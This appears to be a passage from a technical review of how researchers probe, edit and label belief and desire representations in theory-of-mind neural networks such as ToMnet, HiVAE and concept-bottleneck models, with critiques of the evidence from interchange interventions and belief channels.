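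The researchers kept the observation fixed and changed the beliefs just before they reached the part of the network that predicts actions. Reversing strong beliefs, by setting probabilities below 0.2 to 1 and those above 0.8 to 0, changed the predicted immediate reaction in 65.1% of cases and shifted the action probabilities by 0.287. In a separate condition, pushing beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 to the opposite extreme changed the prediction in 16.4% of cases and shifted the probabilities by 0.055.

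Some of the gap comes from the size of the edits, since the first kind changes a belief by at least 0.8 and the second by 0.5 to 0.6. The first kind may also have changed more of the six beliefs at once. Chen and colleagues conclude that beliefs in the model mediate between what a resident observes and what the resident does.

The network's design nearly guarantees this, because its action predictor receives the beliefs but no separate description of the situation. ToMnet's prediction net also receives the query state and the character embedding, so a similar result for $e_{\text{mental}}$ would be more surprising.

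The test also can't show that the six variables mean what their names suggest. Chen and colleagues tie each variable to a language model's representations of "yes" and "no". With this tie, the variables had correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 with residents' own ratings of their beliefs. Without it, all six were reversed, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.34. Removing the tie raised accuracy on immediate reactions from 84.4% to 87.0% but lowered accuracy on the final decision from 91.6% to 85.6%. A reversed variable can affect the predicted action just as strongly, so an intervention would show that the variable affects the prediction but not whether its scale is reversed.

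### Activations the network never normally produces

An edited embedding may be unlike any the prediction net received in training, in which case the net's response may tell us little about how it normally works. Copying from real episodes helps, but it can still create impossible combinations. The edit in the two-episode test moves both the blue and green objects because moving only the blue one would make the embedding represent both in the same place on the right.

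A subspace swap can also produce an effect that the network's ordinary processing doesn't have. Suppose direction $u$ reflects the agent's belief but has no influence on the output, while direction $v$ influences the output but has the same value in every normal episode. Let the donor differ from the base by $\delta u$. If the search settles on the diagonal direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, the swap adds

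$$\frac{u+v}{\sqrt 2}\left(\frac{u+v}{\sqrt 2}\cdot \delta u\right) = \frac{\delta}{2}\,(u+v).$$

This changes $v$ by $\delta/2$, so the prediction changes in step with the belief even though the network never normally uses the belief.

Copying the full activations would reveal the problem. The base and the donor have the same value of $v$, so a full copy has no effect on the output, and any subspace swap that has a larger effect is suspect. Researchers can also test donors with the same belief as the base, which should change nothing, and random edits of the same size. In the two-episode test, the episodes differ only in what the agent saw, so a successful belief edit should also move the base embedding close to the donor's, which the network produces naturally.

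### Information that takes another route

Editing part of $e_{\text{mental}}$ might have no effect even if the network uses the information stored there, because the prediction net might get the same information from somewhere else. It could get the agent's goal from $e_{\text{char}}$, for instance, or the belief from a second copy in another part of $e_{\text{mental}}$.

Prakash and colleagues found two versions of this problem. Copying the activations at the characters and containers didn't change the model's answer, because it altered both the question's reference to the drink and the drink's own label, and the two changes cancelled out. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, the answer changed as they had predicted. In the experiment on who can see whom, copying the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying the question and answer worked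 after layer 31. In the layers between, only copying both worked.

For ToMnet, researchers can edit several routes together or hold one fixed while they edit another. The two-episode test already holds $e_{\text{char}}$ and the query state fixed, and the query state can't supply the agent's belief because the blue object has moved. To look for other copies of the belief inside $e_{\text{mental}}$, researchers could train a new probe after each edit and check whether it still decodes the old belief.

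This problem affects negative results much more than positive ones. If editing one component changes the prediction while everything else stays fixed, the change must have come through that component. When an edit has no effect, researchers need to check the other routes by which the information could reach the prediction before concluding that the network ignores it.

### Mappings that can find any algorithm

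Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They allow any invertible function, however complicated, in place of the rotation $R$. They then prove that, under five assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm that performs the same task. The proof relies heavily on two of these assumptions, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has an activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then compute the algorithm's output and select an activation that makes the network produce it, so the mapping does the computation that the researchers meant to find in the network.

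This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on small networks with random weights. They also matched untrained language models almost perfectly to an algorithm that works out which of two people receives something in a sentence. Two of their smaller language models failed to learn this task in training, but the mapping could still align them with the algorithm.

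The most common safeguard is to restrict the mapping to rotations. In the language-model experiment, the scores for linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's ability during training, whereas the most flexible mappings scored almost perfectly throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings based on this result. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task.

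Testing on new cases is another safeguard, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a mapping will work beyond the inputs used to construct it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mapping failed when they tested it on names not used in training.

The grid layout of $e_{\text{mental}}$ makes both safeguards easier to apply. A rotation of the 32 numbers at one square, shared across all squares, has only 496 free parameters, compared with about 7.5 million for a rotation of all 3,872 numbers. Researchers could fit the shared rotation on beliefs about blue and green in some parts of the maze, then test it on pink and orange in other parts and in new mazes. They could also run the same procedure on an untrained ToMnet, where a high score would show that the result came from the mapping rather than from anything the network had learned.

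A mapping restricted to a shared rotation may miss beliefs if ToMnet stores them in a nonlinear form. A more flexible mapping might find them, but it would be harder to trust.

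## Networks trained with separate belief and goal channels

Researchers can give a network one channel for beliefs and another for desires or goals, and train each on labels. They then know which numbers to read or edit, whereas the methods so far have to look for beliefs and goals in a network whose designers never separated them. But a channel's name, like that of ToMnet's mental-state embedding, reflects only what the designers intended. The channel may carry something else, or hardly affect the predictions.

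The general design is a *concept bottleneck*. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network $g$ turns the input $x$ into concepts that people have named, and a second network $f$ turns the concepts into a prediction:

$$\hat y = f(g(x)).$$

For a knee scan, the concepts might include bone spurs and the prediction might be the severity of arthritis. Because $f$ receives only the concepts, a doctor can correct one and see how the prediction changes. An ordinary network that outputs the concepts alongside its prediction doesn't allow this, because the prediction doesn't depend on the concept output. ToMnet's added belief output has the same limitation.

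### Naming the axes of a layer

In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) predicted where people were heading in a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. They used 75 recordings of participants who had ten minutes to find 34 injured victims in a damaged building. Critical victims took twice as long to treat as the others, were worth three times as many points and died after five minutes. Only some participants knew about this trade-off, and only some knew that a beep meant a victim was nearby.

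The observer has three parts. A fixed rule records what the participant has seen in a grid of probabilities, which fade over time. This grid serves as the participant's belief. A neural network, the *desire model*, turns the grid into an intention, which is the position of the next room or victim. A standard search algorithm turns the intention into an action. Oguntola and colleagues chose fixed rules for two parts because, if all three were neural networks trained end to end, nothing would make the intermediate outputs correspond to beliefs or intentions.

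The recordings show actions but not intentions, so the desire model had no ready-made labels. The researchers sampled possible intentions, favouring nearby victims and doors, and used the search algorithm to work out the action each would produce. They trained a second network to infer the intention from the belief and the action, then labelled the recordings using this network and the place the participant actually visited next.

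*Concept whitening* makes one layer of the desire model easier to interpret. Let $z$ be the layer's activations and $\mu$ their average. The method computes

$$\hat z = Q^{\top} W (z - \mu),$$

where $W$ rescales the activations and removes the correlations between them, and $Q$ is a rotation. Training alternates between predicting intentions and adjusting $Q$ so that axis $j$ is as active as possible on examples of concept $j$. There were ten concepts: four periods of the mission clock, three levels of what the participant knew about the rules, and three for whether a door, a critical victim or another victim was in view.

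Whitening with all ten concepts raised accuracy at predicting intentions from 73.0% to 84.0%. Accuracy was 69.2% without the three knowledge concepts and 41.2% with only the three concepts for what was in view.

None of the ten concepts is a goal or a belief about where a victim is. The knowledge concepts come closest, but a participant's knowledge of the rules stays the same for the whole mission, so it resembles a character trait. The fixed rule supplies the beliefs, and the network doesn't infer them from behaviour.

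The method also doesn't force the prediction to go through the named concepts. The layer has unnamed axes too, and the desire model has connections that carry earlier activations past the layer. Even with only three concepts, the network could in principle still access nearly all the information it had before, so the fall to 41.2% probably came from how the alignment affected training. Starting from the weights of the unwhitened network raised the figure to 54.9%, which fits this explanation.

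Whitening is also awkward for mental states because it makes the axes uncorrelated, whereas beliefs and goals are often correlated. In ToMnet's maze, an agent usually heads for the place where it believes its preferred object is. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that whitening assumes the concepts don't overlap. They instead gave each agent in a game of deception a labelled belief vector $B$ and an unlabelled vector $Z$ for any other information it needed. Since the agent could then put its beliefs into $Z$ and ignore $B$, they added a penalty on the mutual information $I(B;Z)$. The labels for $B$ were the true facts of the game, such as which landmark was the target, so a false belief could appear in $B$ only through an error by the network.

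### Three layers called belief, desire and intention

Labels are expensive, so a natural hope is that the right architecture will produce the distinction without them. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *HiVAE*, built a network with three stacked layers named after beliefs ($b$), desires ($d$) and intentions ($i$). Each layer is a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a random code and learns to reconstruct the input from it. If $h$ summarises the map and the agent's walk so far, the code for layer $l$ is drawn from

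$$q(z_l \mid h, z_{<l}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_l, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_l^2)\big), \qquad l \in \{b, d, i\},$$

where $z_{<l}$ stands for the codes of the earlier layers. A final network predicts the destination from all three codes. The training loss combines errors in predicting the destination, errors in reconstruction and a penalty that keeps the codes close to a prior. No term mentions a belief, a desire or an intention, so the same training with the three names in a different order would produce the same network.

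The researchers simulated 100 pedestrians on a campus map with 3,185 nodes, each making 1,000 walks. They measured the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A perfect prediction scores 0, and a wrong prediction made with full confidence scores 2. HiVAE scored 0.104 after a quarter of the walk and 0.102 after 95% of it, while ToMnet scored 0.858 and 0.718. The three-layer version also did better than versions with one or two layers.

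HiVAE hardly improved as it was given more of the walk, which is odd because a pedestrian's first steps usually fit many destinations. Doering and colleagues suggest that it draws on the agents' past preferences, but they also say that the architecture treats all agents identically. Because the source of HiVAE's early accuracy is unclear, it is hard to attribute any of that accuracy to a representation of desire.

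The simulation also contains no beliefs that could differ from the world. Each pedestrian picks a destination according to its preferences and takes the shortest path there. No place is closed, hidden or moved, so the layer called "belief" has only facts about the map to represent.

Doering and colleagues acknowledge that the layers lack explicit grounding in mental states, and they propose three training objectives to provide it without labels for mental states:

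- **Desires:** walks with the same goal should have similar desire codes.
- **Beliefs:** the belief code should predict observable features of the environment.
- **Intentions:** the intention code should agree with predictions of the next few waypoints.

The objective for beliefs would work against its purpose when a belief is false, which is the case that matters most. If a pedestrian thinks an open café is closed, a code trained to predict the environment should represent it as open. The objective for desires has a similar problem. Two people may go to the same café, one because it is their favourite and the other because they think their favourite is closed. Their desires differ, but the objective would make their desire codes similar.

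### Labelled beliefs that can be false

The data for the group's later structured model include both false beliefs and labels. Doering and colleagues simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places, four for each of six activities such as eating, studying and exercising. An agent has fixed preferences $\pi$ and a list $b$ of 24 ones and zeros marking which places it believes are open. Every place is open, so a false belief is always that a place is closed. For each walk, the agent picks an activity, then a place for it among those it believes are open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

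The network has three encoders. One summarises ten earlier walks by the same agent as $z_d$, another summarises five recent walks as $z_r$, and the third summarises the current walk so far as $z_\tau$. It then computes

$$\hat\pi = \mathrm{softmax}(W_d z_d + c_d), \qquad \hat b = \sigma(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b), \qquad \hat g = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{MLP}([\hat\pi, \hat b, z_\tau])\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns each score into a probability, MLP is a small neural network and $\hat g$ gives the probability of each destination. The belief channel compares an agent's usual habits with its recent ones. If someone who often went to the gym has stopped going, they may think it is closed. Training uses the simulator's true values of $\pi$, $b$ and the destination, and gives extra weight to the places that the agent believes are closed.

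The current walk enters the goal predictor as $z_\tau$, an unlabelled vector of 64 numbers. This is the closest counterpart to ToMnet's $e_{\text{mental}}$, since it summarises the current episode. The labelled channels read only earlier walks, as ToMnet's character net does. So the structured model labels information that ToMnet would mostly put in $e_{\text{char}}$, and its embedding of the current episode is as opaque as ToMnet's. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes this kind of bypass, in which task information can reach the prediction directly, without going through the concepts.

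The researchers also trained a well-matched control. It has the same encoders and learns to output the same labels, but its goal predictor reads $z_d$, $z_r$ and $z_\tau$ directly. A third network has the same encoders and no labels for beliefs or preferences. They tested all three on two patterns of false beliefs that were absent from training. The table gives the percentage of walks for which each network's top choice was the true destination:

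| Network | Familiar agents, half the path | Familiar agents, full path | New agents, half the path | New agents, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belief or preference labels | 26.32 | 41.25 | 28.26 | 41.53 |
| Control: labels, no bottleneck | 28.47 | 43.61 | 28.82 | 44.86 |
| Structured model | 34.38 | 51.87 | 37.99 | 55.90 |
| Bayesian model that assumes near-shortest paths | 33.96 | 94.38 | 39.79 | 94.17 |

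The half-path figures are a better measure of how well each network predicts a destination, because the full path includes the destination itself. At half path, the structured model is about level with the Bayesian one. At full path, the structured model leads the control by 8.26 percentage points for familiar agents, while the labels alone add only 2.36. The Bayesian model identifies the destination about 94% of the time at full path, whereas the neural networks average over all the steps of a walk, which dilutes the last one.

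The structured model's lead over the control doesn't seem to depend on unfamiliar beliefs. On belief patterns from training, it scored 55.56% at full path, 7.64 points above the control's 47.92%. The bottleneck may help mainly because it compresses all information about an agent's past into 48 numbers, which makes it harder for the model to overfit to only 15 training agents.

The bottleneck's lead is not entirely stable. When Doering and colleagues ran another comparison with five random seeds for each network, the control led on the ordinary test set, 25.3% to 19.6%. The two were about equal when the simulator produced many more false beliefs. The researchers therefore claim only that the bottleneck stays competitive while giving people beliefs and desires they can edit, not that it always predicts better.

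### How accurate the belief channel is

The belief channel was correct for 76.1% of the individual places. This is below the roughly 86% that a channel would score by always outputting "open", since the training patterns close an average of only 3.25 of the 24 places.

The researchers therefore prefer the F1 score for closed places, which combines the share of the network's "closed" answers that are correct with the share of closed places that it finds. The selected network scored 33.3% on validation data and about 39% on the test set. Doering and colleagues compare this with a channel that always outputs "open", which would score zero. A tougher baseline is one that always outputs "closed". If a fraction $p$ of the entries are closed, it scores

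$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which is 24% for $p = 0.135$. The channel does detect false beliefs, then, but not very well.

In the simulation with many more false beliefs, the score rose to 52%, and the researchers conclude that the low score was largely due to a shortage of examples. But closed places made up 29.8% of the entries in that simulation, which raised the always-closed baseline to 46%. The network's margin over the baseline shrank from about 15 points to between six and seven.

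The F1 score also fell during training, from a peak of 40.4% to 33.3%, as the network improved at predicting destinations. Doering and colleagues attribute this drop to the growing influence of the goal loss. They selected the final network by its accuracy on goals, without considering the accuracy of its beliefs.

### Editing desires and beliefs

Editing the preference channel had large effects. The researchers replaced an agent's inferred preferences with those of someone set on a different activity, such as getting food instead of going to class, changing nothing else. With hand-made preferences, the total predicted probability of the places for that activity rose by an average of 0.344 for familiar agents at the halfway point. With preferences averaged from the network's own outputs, it rose by 0.135 for new agents.

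The belief edit marked the agent's actual destination as closed and the other places for the same activity as open. The destination's probability fell by 0.0147 for familiar agents and 0.0240 for new ones, and the alternatives gained even less, 0.0061 and 0.0055 respectively. Agents in the simulator never set out for a place they believe is closed, so a network that had learned this rule would have reduced the destination's probability to zero.

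The statistical support for the belief edit is also weaker than it first appears, because each set of test episodes comes from only 15 agents and episodes from the same agent aren't independent. When the researchers averaged each agent's results before testing for significance, the effect became borderline for familiar agents ($p = 0.052$) but remained significant for new agents ($p = 0.0006$).

Another diagnostic suggests that the goal predictor's output depends little on which agent holds which beliefs. Setting every belief to "open" changed the predicted distribution by a KL divergence of about 0.024, but replacing each episode's beliefs with those inferred for a different episode changed it by only about 0.002. This is partly because most places are open in every pattern, so exchanging two agents' beliefs often changes little.

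These edits show how the goal predictor responds, but not whether a real change of mind would have the same effect. To test that, Doering and colleagues gave the simulated agent the edited mental state and let it choose a new destination. The edited network's top prediction matched the agent's choice in 6–22% of cases, and its top five predictions included that choice in 33–47%. Random guesses among 24 places would give about 4% and 21%. Desire edits in the simulation with many false beliefs gave the best results.

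This test included every episode, not just those that ended at one of the agent's three favourite places. The belief edit failed in the original simulation, where marking the destination as closed slightly raised its probability, by 0.0016 for familiar agents and 0.0010 for new ones.

### Why predicting destinations gave little reason to learn beliefs

Removing the belief channel hardly affected accuracy on destinations, and at several points along the path the smaller network did slightly better. Doering and colleagues ran this comparison only on ordinary belief patterns, so the channel may still help on the two patterns they had held out. But the result makes it hard to attribute the structured model's lead over the control to its representation of beliefs.

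A rough calculation shows how little the beliefs were worth. Suppose an agent likes all six activities and all 24 places equally. Before the walk begins, the uncertainty about its destination is $\ln 24 \approx 3.18$ nats. One of the training patterns closes three of the four places to study. If the agent decides to study, an observer who knows its beliefs can be certain where it will go, which saves up to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats. But the agent decides to study only one time in six, so the average saving is

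$$\tfrac{1}{6} \ln 4 \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}.$$

The average over all eight training patterns is also 0.23, or about 7% of the total uncertainty. This is an upper limit, because it assumes an observer who knows the agent's beliefs perfectly. The structured model's estimates are much less accurate, and the walk itself soon reveals much of the same information.

The researchers argue that the belief channel is still useful because it lets people predict what an agent would do if it thought a place was closed, which they can't do with the network that lacks the channel. But if that is the channel's main purpose, its predictions should be accurate, and so far its predictions about beliefs are much worse than those about desires.

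The ablation shows why training data matters when interpreting ToMnet's embedding. In a simulated world like this one, a network trained without labels would gain very little from representing beliefs. The absence of beliefs from its embedding would therefore be better evidence about the simulation than about theory-of-mind networks in general.

### Where belief labels helped

Bianco and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a world where agents often don't know where their target is. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window of an 11 × 11 maze and must find one object among three identical distractors. On average, the target is out of view for about three steps and in view for another three. The agent's planner keeps a probability for each possible position of the target, and these probabilities are the belief labels.

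Over all test cases combined, learning to output beliefs raised accuracy at predicting the target by at most 1.89 percentage points. When the agent couldn't see the target, the gain reached about seven points (58.17% versus 51.11%, after training on 15 mazes). The largest gain, 12.83 points, came in a test where distractors stood in line with the target.

The beliefs mattered more here because they determined what the agent did for about half of each episode. A searching agent may walk away from its target, so an observer that assumes the agent is heading straight for it will often be wrong. In the pedestrian simulation, a false belief usually concerned a place the agent wouldn't have visited anyway.

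The network also differed in design, with a belief output that sits beside the goal output and doesn't feed into it. Deleting the belief output after training would therefore not change any prediction about the target, so the labels must have helped by improving the layers that the two outputs share. Bianco and colleagues suggest that letting the two processes interact might work even better. The structured model has such an interaction, but its small belief effects show that a connection alone isn't enough.

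The results are also weaker evidence about false beliefs than they might seem. The paper describes no event that moves the target, so an agent may not know where the target is but has little opportunity to be confidently wrong about it. The gain of 12.83 points came from cases in which the agent could see the target. In those cases the belief label is the target's position, so the belief output gives the network extra training on the same prediction as the goal output.

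Outside simulators, the labels are a problem. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Modelling of Theory of Mind for Belief Prediction*, trained networks on videos of two people communicating without speech, annotated with each person's beliefs. For one of their two datasets, the network had to classify whether a person's belief about an object appeared, disappeared, was updated or stayed the same. The best version was right in up to 78% of the cases that involved a false belief about the world. But 100 of the 103 such labels in the test set were "stayed the same", so always giving that answer would have scored 97%. The researchers note this imbalance and say that training pushed the networks toward "updated" because it was the most common label overall.

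Labels for goals are easier to get than labels for beliefs, and some networks use only goal labels. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained their network to recognise intentions such as picking up an onion in a cooking game. Doering and colleagues suggest estimating pedestrians' desires by grouping the places they have visited. Estimating beliefs would need more carefully chosen evidence, such as whether someone changes their route only after a transport disruption has been announced.

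### What else a labelled channel can carry

A channel can predict its labels accurately and still carry other information. Researchers who study concept bottlenecks call this *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female. The model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helps it classify them.

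Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage about the task in terms of mutual information. Applied to the belief about place $j$ and the destination $g$, a channel leaks if

$$I(\hat b_j; g) > I(b_j; g),$$

that is, if the network's estimate of the belief tells more about the destination than the true belief does. In one of their examples, a model learns two yes-or-no concepts and predicts whether at least one of them is true. When training put little weight on the concept labels, the activation for the first concept became a strong predictor of both the second concept and the final answer.

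Leakage is impossible in their *hard* bottlenecks, which train the concepts separately from the task and round them to 0 or 1 before passing them on. The structured model trains everything together and passes on probabilities, so leakage is possible. Beliefs of 0.71 and 0.74 that the gym is open would both count as "open", but the goal predictor could use the difference to predict where the agent is going. The F1 score fell during training, as one would expect if the channel had come to carry some of this extra information, but other explanations fit equally well.

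Researchers could check this directly, since the simulator provides the true beliefs. They could estimate both sides of the inequality, or round the channel's outputs and see whether the predictions get worse. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead compares a model's accuracy when it uses its own concepts with its accuracy when it receives the true ones. If a goal predictor uses the channel as its label suggests, true beliefs should help it. If they make it less accurate, it has been relying on something else. Doering and colleagues ran their network with the true beliefs inserted but don't report its accuracy.

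### From labelled channels to unlabelled embeddings

Researchers know what a labelled channel such as $\hat b$ is supposed to represent because they chose its labels, so the question becomes how closely it matches them, which they can measure. They still have to ask what the rest of the network represents, including $z_\tau$, as they do for ToMnet's $e_{\text{mental}}$.

Success with labels shows that the agents' behaviour contains enough information to recover their beliefs to some degree. As with ToMnet's added belief output, it doesn't show that a network trained only on behaviour would recover them. If direct training on beliefs reaches an F1 score of only 39%, a probe on an embedding learned from the same walks without belief labels is unlikely to do much better, and a low probe score would not be evidence that the network had failed to encode beliefs it could have inferred.

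Labelled channels also help researchers interpret the size of an intervention's effect. Editing the structured model's beliefs changed the probability of a destination by only about two percentage points, even though their location in the model was known. An equally small effect in ToMnet would therefore not prove that researchers had edited the wrong component. The network might encode the right information, but its predictions might depend little on it.

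The most direct comparison would be between two networks that differ only in their labels. Doering and colleagues trained such a pair, the control and a network without belief or preference labels. Both have the same encoders and the same access to the agent's past. The control's belief output is about as accurate as the structured model's. Fitting the same kind of output to the frozen encoders of the network without those labels would show how much of that accuracy comes from the labels and how much from learning to predict destinations. The test would be more informative in a world like that of Bianco and colleagues, where modelling beliefs can noticeably improve an observer's predictions.
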